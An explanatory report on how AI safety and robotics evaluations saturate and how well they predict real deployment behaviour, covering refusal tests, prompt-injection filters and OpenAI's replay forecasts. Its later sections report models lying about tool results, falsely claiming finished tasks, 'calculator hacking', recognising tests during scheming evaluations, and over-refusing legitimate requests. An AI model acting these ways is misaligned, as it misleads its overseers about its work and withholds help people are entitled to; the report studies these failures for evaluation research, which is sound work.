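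Real rankings also depend on the test conditions. ManiFlow did better than π0.5 on four of the five real tasks under familiar conditions, but π0.5 was more often ahead when the conditions changed. A simulator's ranking could therefore match one real ranking but not another from the same laboratory.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to address the shortage of real trials with *RoboArena*. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and surroundings. In each comparison, they ran two policies without knowing which was which and recorded the one they preferred. The study combined more than 600 comparisons into a ranking of seven policies. That is an average of about 29 per pair, although indirect comparisons also help, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A is probably better than C.

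RoboArena's tasks are more varied than those of a single laboratory, and nobody selected them because a particular model failed. But researchers thought of them, so they aren't a representative sample of what people would ask robots to do in a household or factory. The results are still a good standard for checking simulators, because they come from real robots and don't depend on one team's choices.

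*PolaRiS* (2025) uses short videos of real places to build simulated copies in which a robot can move objects. Before testing, the policies get a little extra training on simulated data to get used to how the simulator looks, much as Zhang and colleagues gave language models extra training before comparing them. In paired tests, its results matched real performance much better than those of existing simulated benchmarks. Like SIMPLER and the navigation study, it improved the match by making the simulation more like the real setting.

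Disturbances may still help where the clean test is as narrow as LIBERO. A model that repeats memorised movements will fail once people move things around, and the clean score won't show this. But the studies of LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR didn't compare models' scores with the same models' success on real robots. That comparison could start with the seven RoboArena policies, although seven are too few to tell which of two good tests predicts real success better.

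A realistic test also has to run the controller at the settings it will use in practice. In LIBERO, *Flex-π* gives its model a new observation after every 10 movements, or about twice a second. On the real robot, the same design carries out 32 movements between observations, which takes just over a second. Given how much a similar change mattered for π0.5, a buyer should ask for simulated results at the real robot's settings, whether or not the simulation also moves objects from their usual positions.

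## How developers make saturated safety tests harder

Language model developers also test whether their models refuse dangerous or abusive requests, and leading models now score above 99% on some of these tests. Developers have made the tests harder by rewriting the requests and by collecting conversations that earlier models handled badly.

### What a refusal test measures

A refusal test is a set of harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. The evaluator sends each one to the model, and a grader, usually another language model, marks the answer as safe or unsafe under the developer's policy. The score is the share of safe answers. A refusal counts as safe, and so does an answer that helps with the legitimate part of a request but leaves out the dangerous part.

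A model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful requests, so evaluators also need harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). OpenAI (2024) reported both measures in the system card for o1, its safety report on the model. On harmful requests that combined text and images, GPT-4o looked slightly better, with safe answers to 99% compared with 96% for o1. But GPT-4o answered only 48% of the harmless ones, compared with 96% for o1.

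The grader's mistakes also matter more as scores approach 100%. Suppose a model gives 3 unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful requests, and the grader wrongly marks 0.5% of the safe answers as unsafe. The evaluator will count about eight failures, but five of those answers were safe. Two models whose scores differ by a few tenths of a point may differ only in how often the grader misjudges their answers.

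### OpenAI's standard and challenging sets

By the end of 2024, OpenAI's models scored almost the same on its standard set of harmful requests, so the company added a "challenging" set. The table gives the results from the o1 system card in per cent.

| | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set, safe answers | 99 | 99 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Standard set, harmless requests answered | 91 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
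| Challenging set, safe answers | 71.3 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 92 |

The three o1 models, which can reason about OpenAI's safety rules before they answer, scored clearly higher than GPT-4o on the challenging set. They also answered about as many harmless requests as GPT-4o did, so their higher scores didn't come just from refusing more. But the o1 models scored nearly the same as one another, and the next generation did no better. In OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, o1 and o3 both scored 92% and o4-mini scored 90%.

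Although o3 and o1 had equal averages, their scores differed by topic. When asked for self-harm instructions, o3 gave safe answers every time and o1 85% of the time. On threatening hate speech, o1 gave safe answers 91% of the time and o3 82%. A counselling service and a discussion forum might therefore choose different models. Some of these gaps could be due to chance if the topics contain few requests. One topic in the standard set had only 30, so two unsafe answers were enough to lower o4-mini's score to 93%.

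### Conversations that earlier models handled badly

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced the Production Benchmarks to replace the standard set. These are conversations modelled on real use of ChatGPT, in several languages, and most of them have many rounds of messages. The next table combines o3's percentage scores from two system cards for the topics that have the same name in all three tests.

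| | Standard | Challenging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 99 | 90 | 67.2 |
| Threatening hate speech | 100 | 82 | 74.6 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | 91 | 73.9 |
| Violent crime | 100 | 96 | 83.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 100 | 91 | 77.9 |
| Self-harm instructions | 100 | 100 | 89.4 |

The comparison is rough, because OpenAI notes that results for models already in use come from their latest versions, and the graders may have changed too. Even so, the drops are large, and they vary by topic. o3's weakest topic was hate speech on the challenging set and harassment on the production set, so a developer deciding what to fix first would choose differently depending on which set they used.

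The production set also showed larger gaps between models. ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, beat o3 on all 11 topics, by 0.7 to 14.5 points. On StrongReject, an older test that uses known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), the two models' scores were never more than half a point apart.

Some of ChatGPT agent's lead may come from how OpenAI chose the conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the company built the set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. If o3 was one of those models, the selection would put it at a disadvantage, as other filtered tests do to the models used to filter them.

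OpenAI warns in the same card that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic", and repeats this in its card for GPT-5.6. So we can't conclude that o3 mishandled a third of real conversations involving harassment. OpenAI separately estimates how often models fail in ordinary use, using a broader sample of conversations.

A lower score doesn't always mean more dangerous answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the faster version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content, but the researchers who read its answers judged the violations low in severity. A test that only marks answers as safe or unsafe counts a mild violation the same as a serious one.

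### Tracking successive models on the production set

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives production scores for four successive versions of ChatGPT's faster model. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 92.1 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Non-violent crime | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| Extremism | 100 | 98.1 | 100 | 94.3 |
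| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Self-harm | 83.6 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 |

GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.3 on six of the eight topics, but only the drops for gore and sexual content were statistically significant. The 7.7-point drop for hate was not significant, even though it was larger than the 5.1-point drop for sexual content.

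This can happen because OpenAI used McNemar's test, which looks only at conversations where one model's answer was safe and the other's wasn't. If the models are equally safe, each should give the safe answer in about half of these. Suppose there are 100 conversations, and the new model fails eight that the old one passed and never the reverse. The probability of a split at least that uneven is 0.8%, so the 8-point drop is significant. If the new model instead fails 14 that the old one passed but passes six that the old one failed, the drop is again 8 points, but the probability is 11.5%, so it is not significant. Significance also depends on the number of conversations in each topic.

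The card compares GPT-5.5 only with GPT-5.3, the version before it, which could miss a slow decline. Scores on sexual content involving minors fell with every release, by 11.4 points in total, but the latest drop wasn't statistically significant by itself. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.1 on the same conversations would show whether the longer decline is more than chance. These scores are also for the model without the extra safeguards OpenAI runs around it, so users may see fewer unsafe answers than the model produces.

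A refusal test should measure both how safely a model answers and how often it refuses harmless requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, handled challenging requests from real use and from people trying to elicit unsafe answers more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Improvement on both measures is better evidence of progress than a higher safety score alone, because a developer could raise that score by making the model more cautious.

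### Simulated users and persistent attackers

OpenAI has also replaced fixed conversations with simulated ones, in which another model plays the user and reacts to each answer. These tests can saturate too. In simulated conversations about mental health, GPT-5.1 gave safe answers only 81.8% of the time, but the next three versions scored between 99.9% and 100%, which is too close to rank them.

For jailbreaks, the GPT-5.4 Thinking card replaced StrongReject with simulated attackers that adapt over a conversation. The score reflects the worst case, so it depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a model has a 95% chance of withstanding each of 20 independent attacks, it has a 36% chance of withstanding all of them. An evaluator can lower every score by allowing more attempts. A single mistake by the grader can also turn a success into a failure. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant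 did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on this test but called the result directional because it was still changing the test.

### Anthropic's reworded requests

Anthropic provides the clearest example of a safety test that was called harder but did not lower scores. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that recent models were nearly perfect on its standard requests, which made changes in behaviour hard to detect. The standard set has about 6,000 handwritten prompts. For the harder version, Anthropic generated 140,000 prompts by computer, half harmful and half harmless, on 14 of the 15 original topics.

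It made the harmful requests harder by hiding their purpose. The new version might only imply a crime that the original request openly described. It made the harmless requests harder by adding long justifications or an academic setting. For example, a question about how unconscious bias forms gained an introduction from a psychology student who needed the answer for a thesis.

The harder set is only in English, so the table uses the English results from the standard set as well. All figures are percentages.

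| | Safe answers, standard | Safe answers, harder | Harmless requests refused, standard | Harmless requests refused, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11 | 99.18 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48 | 99.28 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00 | 98.62 | 0.04 | 6.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60 | 98.40 | 0.04 | 8.50 |

The new wording barely changed scores on harmful requests. No model's score fell by more than 0.4 points, Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher, and the gap between the best and worst models was 0.88 points on both sets. The two Opus models differed by 0.1 points on the harder set, which was statistically significant mainly because the set contained so many prompts. Anthropic's staff examined the answers and found no meaningful difference in safety.

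There is also a limit to how far an evaluator can disguise a harmful request. If the wording gives no sign of bad intent, an innocent person could have written it, and refusing may no longer be the right response.

The harmless requests separated the models far better and reversed their ranking. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 refused the fewest harmless requests on the standard set and the most on the harder one. In one case, a medical student described a hospital placement at length, then asked which symptoms suggest chemical exposure. Opus 4.6 answered, but Sonnet 4.5 treated the detailed background as a possible attempt to appear legitimate and declined.

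Whether this ranking is useful depends on how people write. Sonnet 4.5 would frustrate students who explain themselves at length, but it would answer most people who ask the same question directly. People with bad intentions can also invent a backstory, so a model is sometimes right to distrust one. Anthropic describes adding justifications only to the harmless requests. Adding the same ones to harmful requests would help show whether Opus 4.6's low refusal rate on harmless requests reflects good judgement or a willingness to believe any story.

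### When the harder set gives higher scores

Two months later, Anthropic ran the same tests on Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners. Mythos Preview gave safe answers to 97.84% of the harmful requests in the standard set and 99.14% of those in the harder set.

Mythos Preview scored lower on the standard set mainly because the two sets no longer covered the same topics. Anthropic had added requests about illegal and controlled substances to the standard set but not to the harder one, and Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of those requests. The standard set had about 16 topics by then, so if they all counted equally, a 25% failure rate on one would lower the overall score by about 1.6 points. Without that topic, Mythos Preview would have scored roughly 99.4% on the standard set, slightly above its score on the harder one. Language doesn't explain the gap, since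 the model's English score on the standard set was even lower, at 97.64%.

"Harder" therefore describes how Anthropic wrote the prompts, and is a poor guide to how models score on them. Adding one ordinary topic revealed a weakness that thousands of disguised requests on the old topics could not have found. Adding it also separated the models on the standard set, where Opus 4.6 led Mythos Preview by 1.4 points, while on the harder set the two were within the margin of error.

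The harder set of harmless requests was also no longer useful for ranking the newest models. Mythos Preview refused 0.02% of them, Opus 4.6 0.04%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.16%. The set could still show whether a future model had started refusing harmless requests because they came with long explanations.

The same models differed much more in longer conversations. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, all three gave safe answers between 99.4% and 99.6% of the time. Over whole conversations, Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 76% and Opus 4.6 in 64%. The margins of error are as wide as 14 points, but the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is statistically significant. The conversations also had their own grading rules, which covered things like when the model suggested a crisis service, so some of the drop comes from stricter marking.

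Later results also varied by topic. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 performed much like earlier models overall and rarely refused harmless requests, but did worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. A decline like this could easily go unnoticed in an overall score near 100%.

### Filters and harmless requests that look like attacks

Many developers also run a separate filter that screens requests before the model answers. Among other things, it catches prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its operator's rules. The filter gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

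Researchers often summarise how well such filters perform with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless request. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The measure averages over every possible threshold for blocking a request, including many that would block far too many legitimate users.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also measured how many attacks each filter caught when it was allowed to block only 1%, 5% or 10% of harmless requests. One of its test sets combined 339 attacks with 339 harmless requests containing words typical of attacks. The table gives averages over three training runs.

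| | ROC-AUC | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | At 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.92 | 23% | 75% |
| DeBERTa | 0.88 | 35% | 64% |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 11% | 57% |
| RoBERTa with hand-written rules | 0.76 | 28% | 53% |

The filter with the highest ROC-AUC, which only counts words and word pairs, didn't catch the most attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding rules to RoBERTa lowered its ROC-AUC but more than doubled the number of attacks it caught at that rate.

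The ranking at a 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain, though. One per cent of 339 harmless requests is about three, so a few unusual prompts determine the threshold. DeBERTa's result also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The good result for word frequencies may partly reflect differences in vocabulary, since the attacks and harmless requests came from different collections. The safer conclusion is that a high ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee good detection at a usable false-alarm rate.

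An existing filter, LLM Guard, did much worse on the test set with harmless lookalikes. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 0.3% of the attacks in that set, compared with 33% in a more conventional one. The attacks also came from different collections, so the lookalikes may not explain the whole difference.

### Why rare attacks make false alarms so important

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when nearly all requests are harmless. If a share π of requests are attacks, and the filter catches a share t of them and blocks a share f of harmless requests, then

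share of alarms that are real attacks = πt / ( πt + (1 − π)f ).

The next table applies this to the word-frequency filter at its 1% setting. The first column uses the test set, and the second uses a hypothetical service where one request in 1,000 is an attack.

| | Test set | Invented service |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 339 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 339 | 99,900 |
| Attacks caught | 79 | 23 |
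| False alarms | 3 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are real attacks | 96% | 2% |

The filter works equally well in both columns, but on the service, 98% of its alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter would have to block no more than about one harmless request in 4,300 while catching 23% of attacks. A test with 339 harmless requests is far too small to measure a rate that low.

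The example assumes that the filter blocks 1% of the service's harmless requests. It would probably block fewer at the threshold used in the test, because most real requests don't resemble attacks. The operator would need to run the filter on a large random sample of real requests to measure the actual rate.

A threshold can also stop working while the ROC-AUC stays high. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) studied filters that remove planted false documents before a model reads them. After one change to how the planted documents were made, a filter that had missed none of them missed 98.6%, although its ROC-AUC was still 0.953. The filter still mostly scored planted documents higher than genuine ones, but nearly all the planted documents now scored below the threshold. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false alarms, the filter missed 32.1% of them. The paper also found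 that 12 of 21 published evaluations of such defences did not report a false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

False alarms can also affect ordinary benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 has filters that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and it dropped significantly in rankings where testers counted refusals as failures. The filters seem to activate less often in real use. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data in which more than 95% of sessions never switched to the older model. But if 4% of sessions did switch and only 0.1% involved real misuse, at least 39 of every 40 switches would have affected a legitimate user.

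## Forecasts from hard safety prompts compared with behaviour in production

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether hard safety prompts predict how often models fail in production, meaning real use after release. They compared forecasts from hard prompts with forecasts from ordinary conversations, and checked both against how new ChatGPT models then behaved.

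### Replaying ordinary conversations

The method that competes with hard prompts is deployment simulation, or replay for short. It has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have a grader check each reply for known kinds of failure. A separate automated audit looks for new kinds.
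4. Use the share of replies that contain each kind of failure as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

If 30 of 300,000 replayed replies contain harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The researchers mostly describe errors as factors, so this forecast would be off by a factor of two if the real rate were 5 or 20 per 100,000.

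The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" (reasoning) versions of four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with crimes, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, developers who connect to the models directly, users who had not let OpenAI use their data, and conversations with attachments, so the rates apply to only part of real use.

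### Turning a hard-prompt score into a rate

The rival forecast used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which the company selected from real use because models had failed on them. If the new model showed a type of failure more often than the old model on these prompts, the researchers predicted that failure would become more common.

Forecasting a rate takes another step, because a model might fail on 10% of the hard prompts but only 0.02% of ordinary messages. For each kind of failure, the researchers fitted the line

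log(q) = α log(x) + β,

where x is the failure rate on the hard prompts and q is the failure rate in production. The slope α determines how strongly the forecast responds to the score. If α is 1, doubling x doubles the forecast, and if α is 0, the score makes no difference. The data for each line came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so each line had only three points. The table shows the figures for hate.

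| | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 18.6 forecast, 39.0 actual |

GPT-5 failed on the hard prompts more than five times as often as GPT-5.2, yet it produced less hate in production. The three points are therefore far from a straight line, and the best fit has a slope of only about 0.16, so doubling the hard-prompt failure rate raises the forecast by about 12%. GPT-5.4 failed on the hard prompts nearly three times as often as GPT-5.2, but its forecast production rate was only slightly above GPT-5.2's actual rate. GPT-5.4's actual rate was more than double GPT-5.2's.

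A failure rate of zero causes a further problem, because zero has no logarithm. The researchers therefore replaced the raw rate, K failures divided by N prompts, with (K + ½)/(N + 1). With 300 prompts and no failures, that gives about 0.17%. When there are no failures, the estimate depends only on the number of prompts.

### Whether failures would become more or less common

There were hard prompts for nine kinds of failure. Across three model updates, starting with the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, that gave 27 changes to forecast.

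| Change in the production rate | Changes | Replay right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Neither method predicted small changes well, but those matter less, and some are probably noise. The rate of self-harm failures, for instance, went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000. For larger changes, replay was right 92% of the time and hard prompts 54%, little better than chance.

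Three of the hard prompts' six wrong forecasts were for extremism. No model failed any of the hard extremism prompts, so the scores were tied at every update, and Williams and colleagues counted ties as wrong forecasts. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and hard prompts in 7 of 10. The ties are still a real weakness, because they show that the extremism prompts had become saturated even though OpenAI had chosen them for their difficulty. The prompts did not predict the rise in the production rate from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4.

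With only 13 changes, the result could also be partly luck. The methods disagreed on five of them, and replay was right all five times. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would get all five right about 6% of the time. The 13 changes also come from only three updates, and changes within the same update are probably not independent.

Scores on the hard prompts tended to move together across topics. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, failures on the hard prompts became more common on all eight topics other than extremism, but in production they rose on only four. This may be because GPT-5.1 was generally less careful with difficult requests, while the changes on ordinary requests varied by topic. Replay correctly predicted falls in help with violent and non-violent crime, but it had a similar problem at the next update. It predicted a fall in all nine kinds of failure, so it missed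 a rise in forbidden sexual content from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000, which the hard prompts also missed.

### Failure rates for GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 is the strictest test because the researchers settled their forecasts before looking at its production data. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies. The last column is a baseline forecast, which assumes that nothing would change.

| | Actual | Replay | Hard prompts | GPT-5.2's rate |
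|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent crime | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

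Replay was closer than hard prompts in six of the nine categories. To test the difference, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the actual count would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast p and K failures in N replies, the score is

−[ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ] / N,

and lower is better. If the two methods were equally good, the difference in each category would be as likely to favour one as the other. Nine categories give 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of winners. In 24 of them, replay would have done at least as well as it really did, so p = 24/512 = 0.047.

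The researchers say this result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected mistakes after seeing the outcomes. Replay was ahead in all three analyses, but the strength of the evidence varied a lot. According to the June version by Williams and colleagues, replay did better in seven of the nine categories with the forecasts they registered before release (p = 0.13), eight with forecasts from an improved version of the method (p = 0.006), and six after they fixed an error in the hard-prompt calculation.

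Almost all of replay's lead in the total score comes from sexual content, non-violent crime and extremism. In two of these, the hard prompts had stopped producing failures. GPT-5.4 handled every hard prompt about non-violent crime safely, so the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the actual rate. The production rate had barely changed, but a developer who relied on the perfect score would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

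Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates gives a harder baseline to beat. The hard prompts were more accurate than this baseline in only four of the nine categories, and their total score was clearly worse. OpenAI already knew the old rates, so in this study the hard prompts did not improve on the rate forecasts it could already make. Replay was more accurate than the old rates in seven of the nine categories, although the total scores were close.

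Over all 20 kinds of failure, replay did not forecast better than assuming no change. It was closer for 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in the test of whether it was better). Replay had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 rates that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Among the larger changes, the rate at which the model lied about its use of tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and replay had forecast 198. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much. Replay also wrongly forecast an improvement in fabricated facts, predicting a fall from 268 to 127 per 100,000 when the rate actually rose to 322.

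Across 60 forecasts for three models, replay's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. This figure makes replay look more accurate than it is, because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming no change. The typical size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

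### Calculator hacking

Replay's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer would have expected an 85% drop from the forecast, but the rate more than tripled.

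To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own production conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any remaining gap between replay and production had to come from the replay software. This gap explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the biggest error for any kind of failure would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the replayed replies came from a different software set-up than the one ChatGPT uses, and has since changed this. Harder test cases would not have helped. As with the navigation robots that slid along virtual walls, the simulation had to be made more accurate.

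Calculator hacking is also the best argument for replay. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and nobody had prompts to test for it because nobody knew about it. When the researchers later ran their automated audit on replayed GPT-5.1 conversations, they found the behaviour, so they could have caught it before release. This is one example of a fairly common failure, so it doesn't show how well the audit would find rarer ones.

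### How far to trust the comparison

The study covers four models in one series from one company. It used only one method of converting hard-prompt scores into rates, and three points are very few for fitting a line. A formula that started from the last model's production rate and adjusted it slightly for the new score might have done better. But the choice of formula can't explain the poor results on direction, which didn't depend on it.

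The study is also limited because the same graders, based on GPT-5 Thinking, judged the replies before and after release. It therefore tests whether replay predicts the graders' verdicts, some of which may be wrong. Suppose the true failure rate doubles from 5 to 10 per 100,000, replay misses the rise entirely, and the graders wrongly flag another 20 harmless replies per 100,000 in each sample. The forecast would be 25 and the measured rate 30, an error of only 1.2-fold instead of twofold. False alarms would also make the assumption of no change look more accurate. OpenAI had checked the graders in earlier work, but when failures are this rare, even a very small share of false alarms matters.

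Production rates also change over time. For the typical kind of failure, the rate varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users' behaviour can't explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues think replaying only the most recent conversations would reduce the error.

Finally, OpenAI was assessing its own methods with private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. However, the company registered its forecasts and reported results unfavourable to replay. Correcting a mistyped production rate removed an apparent lead over the assumption of no change. OpenAI also had no obvious reason to make Challenging Prompts look bad, since it uses them in launch decisions. It has kept both methods, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on each.

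### Whether models recognise the tests

Evaluation awareness might also make hard tests poor predictors, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

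A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was being tested for good behaviour. They found such remarks in 26.8% of runs on a group of 15 tests for scheming, meaning covert misbehaviour, and in 0.018% of production conversations. Almost all the test runs with such remarks came from one large test about sabotaging safety research, where 44% of runs contained them. In eight of the 15 tests, the model never made such a remark.

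These results can't explain why Challenging Prompts forecast poorly, because those prompts were not among the tests measured, which covered scheming, cheating, programming, mathematics and difficult research questions. Challenging Prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says its tests drawn from production don't have this problem. The poor forecasts are more likely due to how OpenAI selected the prompts, since a new model can do better on prompts that its predecessors failed without doing better on ordinary requests.

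Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right choice less often in tests than in comparable production situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

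Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the test's true purpose raised the score substantially, and telling it a false one lowered the score. For example, an agent that believes a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work. Such failures come from construct-irrelevant difficulty, because they depend on the agent's guess about what the evaluator is measuring, and they would make the agent look more dangerous than it is.

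### Public conversations and a synthetic stress test

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from replaying 100,000 of these conversations had an average error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent production data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two GPT-5 models would do better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not enough to choose between two similar models with much confidence.

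The strongest evidence in favour of stress tests also comes from WildChat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking of the models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting human oversight.

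For the 11 models that had both scores, the rank correlation was 0.97, with a 95% interval from about 0.90 to 0.99. The two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This is surprising, because two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for this agreement and don't know which is right. Everyday replies may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high, in which case a synthetic stress test and a sample of ordinary chats would both measure something important. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends largely on common faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much, which also turn up in ordinary chats. The agreement would then be weak evidence about rare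 and serious failures.

Release dates may also account for part of the agreement. Both sets of scores followed a similar trend over time, and Zhu's analysis of capability benchmarks showed that such a trend can make unrelated tests correlate strongly. The judge might also favour other OpenAI models. Using the older o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Nobody has compared the other developers' WildChat scores with their production failures, so the correlation is only between two sets of test scores.

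The Petri result is compatible with the poor record of Challenging Prompts. Petri's score ranked 11 models from several developers by overall behaviour, and those models probably differ more than successive versions of GPT-5 do. Challenging Prompts was used to predict whether one kind of failure would rise or fall between two similar models. The Petri ranking should also be less distorted by which models failed earlier, because Petri generates its conversations, whereas OpenAI collected its prompts from models' past failures.

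### Failures of agents

WildChat was much less useful for forecasting failures linked to longer tasks and tool use, such as lying about a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a job. This is mainly because its short chats from 2023 contain few situations where an agent could fail in these ways. Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors for six such kinds of failure were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since 95% of all their forecasts were within a factor of 11.

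Even with recent data, replaying an agent's work is difficult. An agent may take hundreds of steps that read or change files, and those files may no longer exist in the same state. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the evaluator wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They tried this on about 120,000 programming tasks from OpenAI staff.

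When a third model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the imitation 11.6% of the time with a basic version of the simulation. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could see the original task, the program's files and past tool responses. GPT-5.4's failure rates in these simulations were also close to its real ones. The study includes forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, but no comparison with its production rates.

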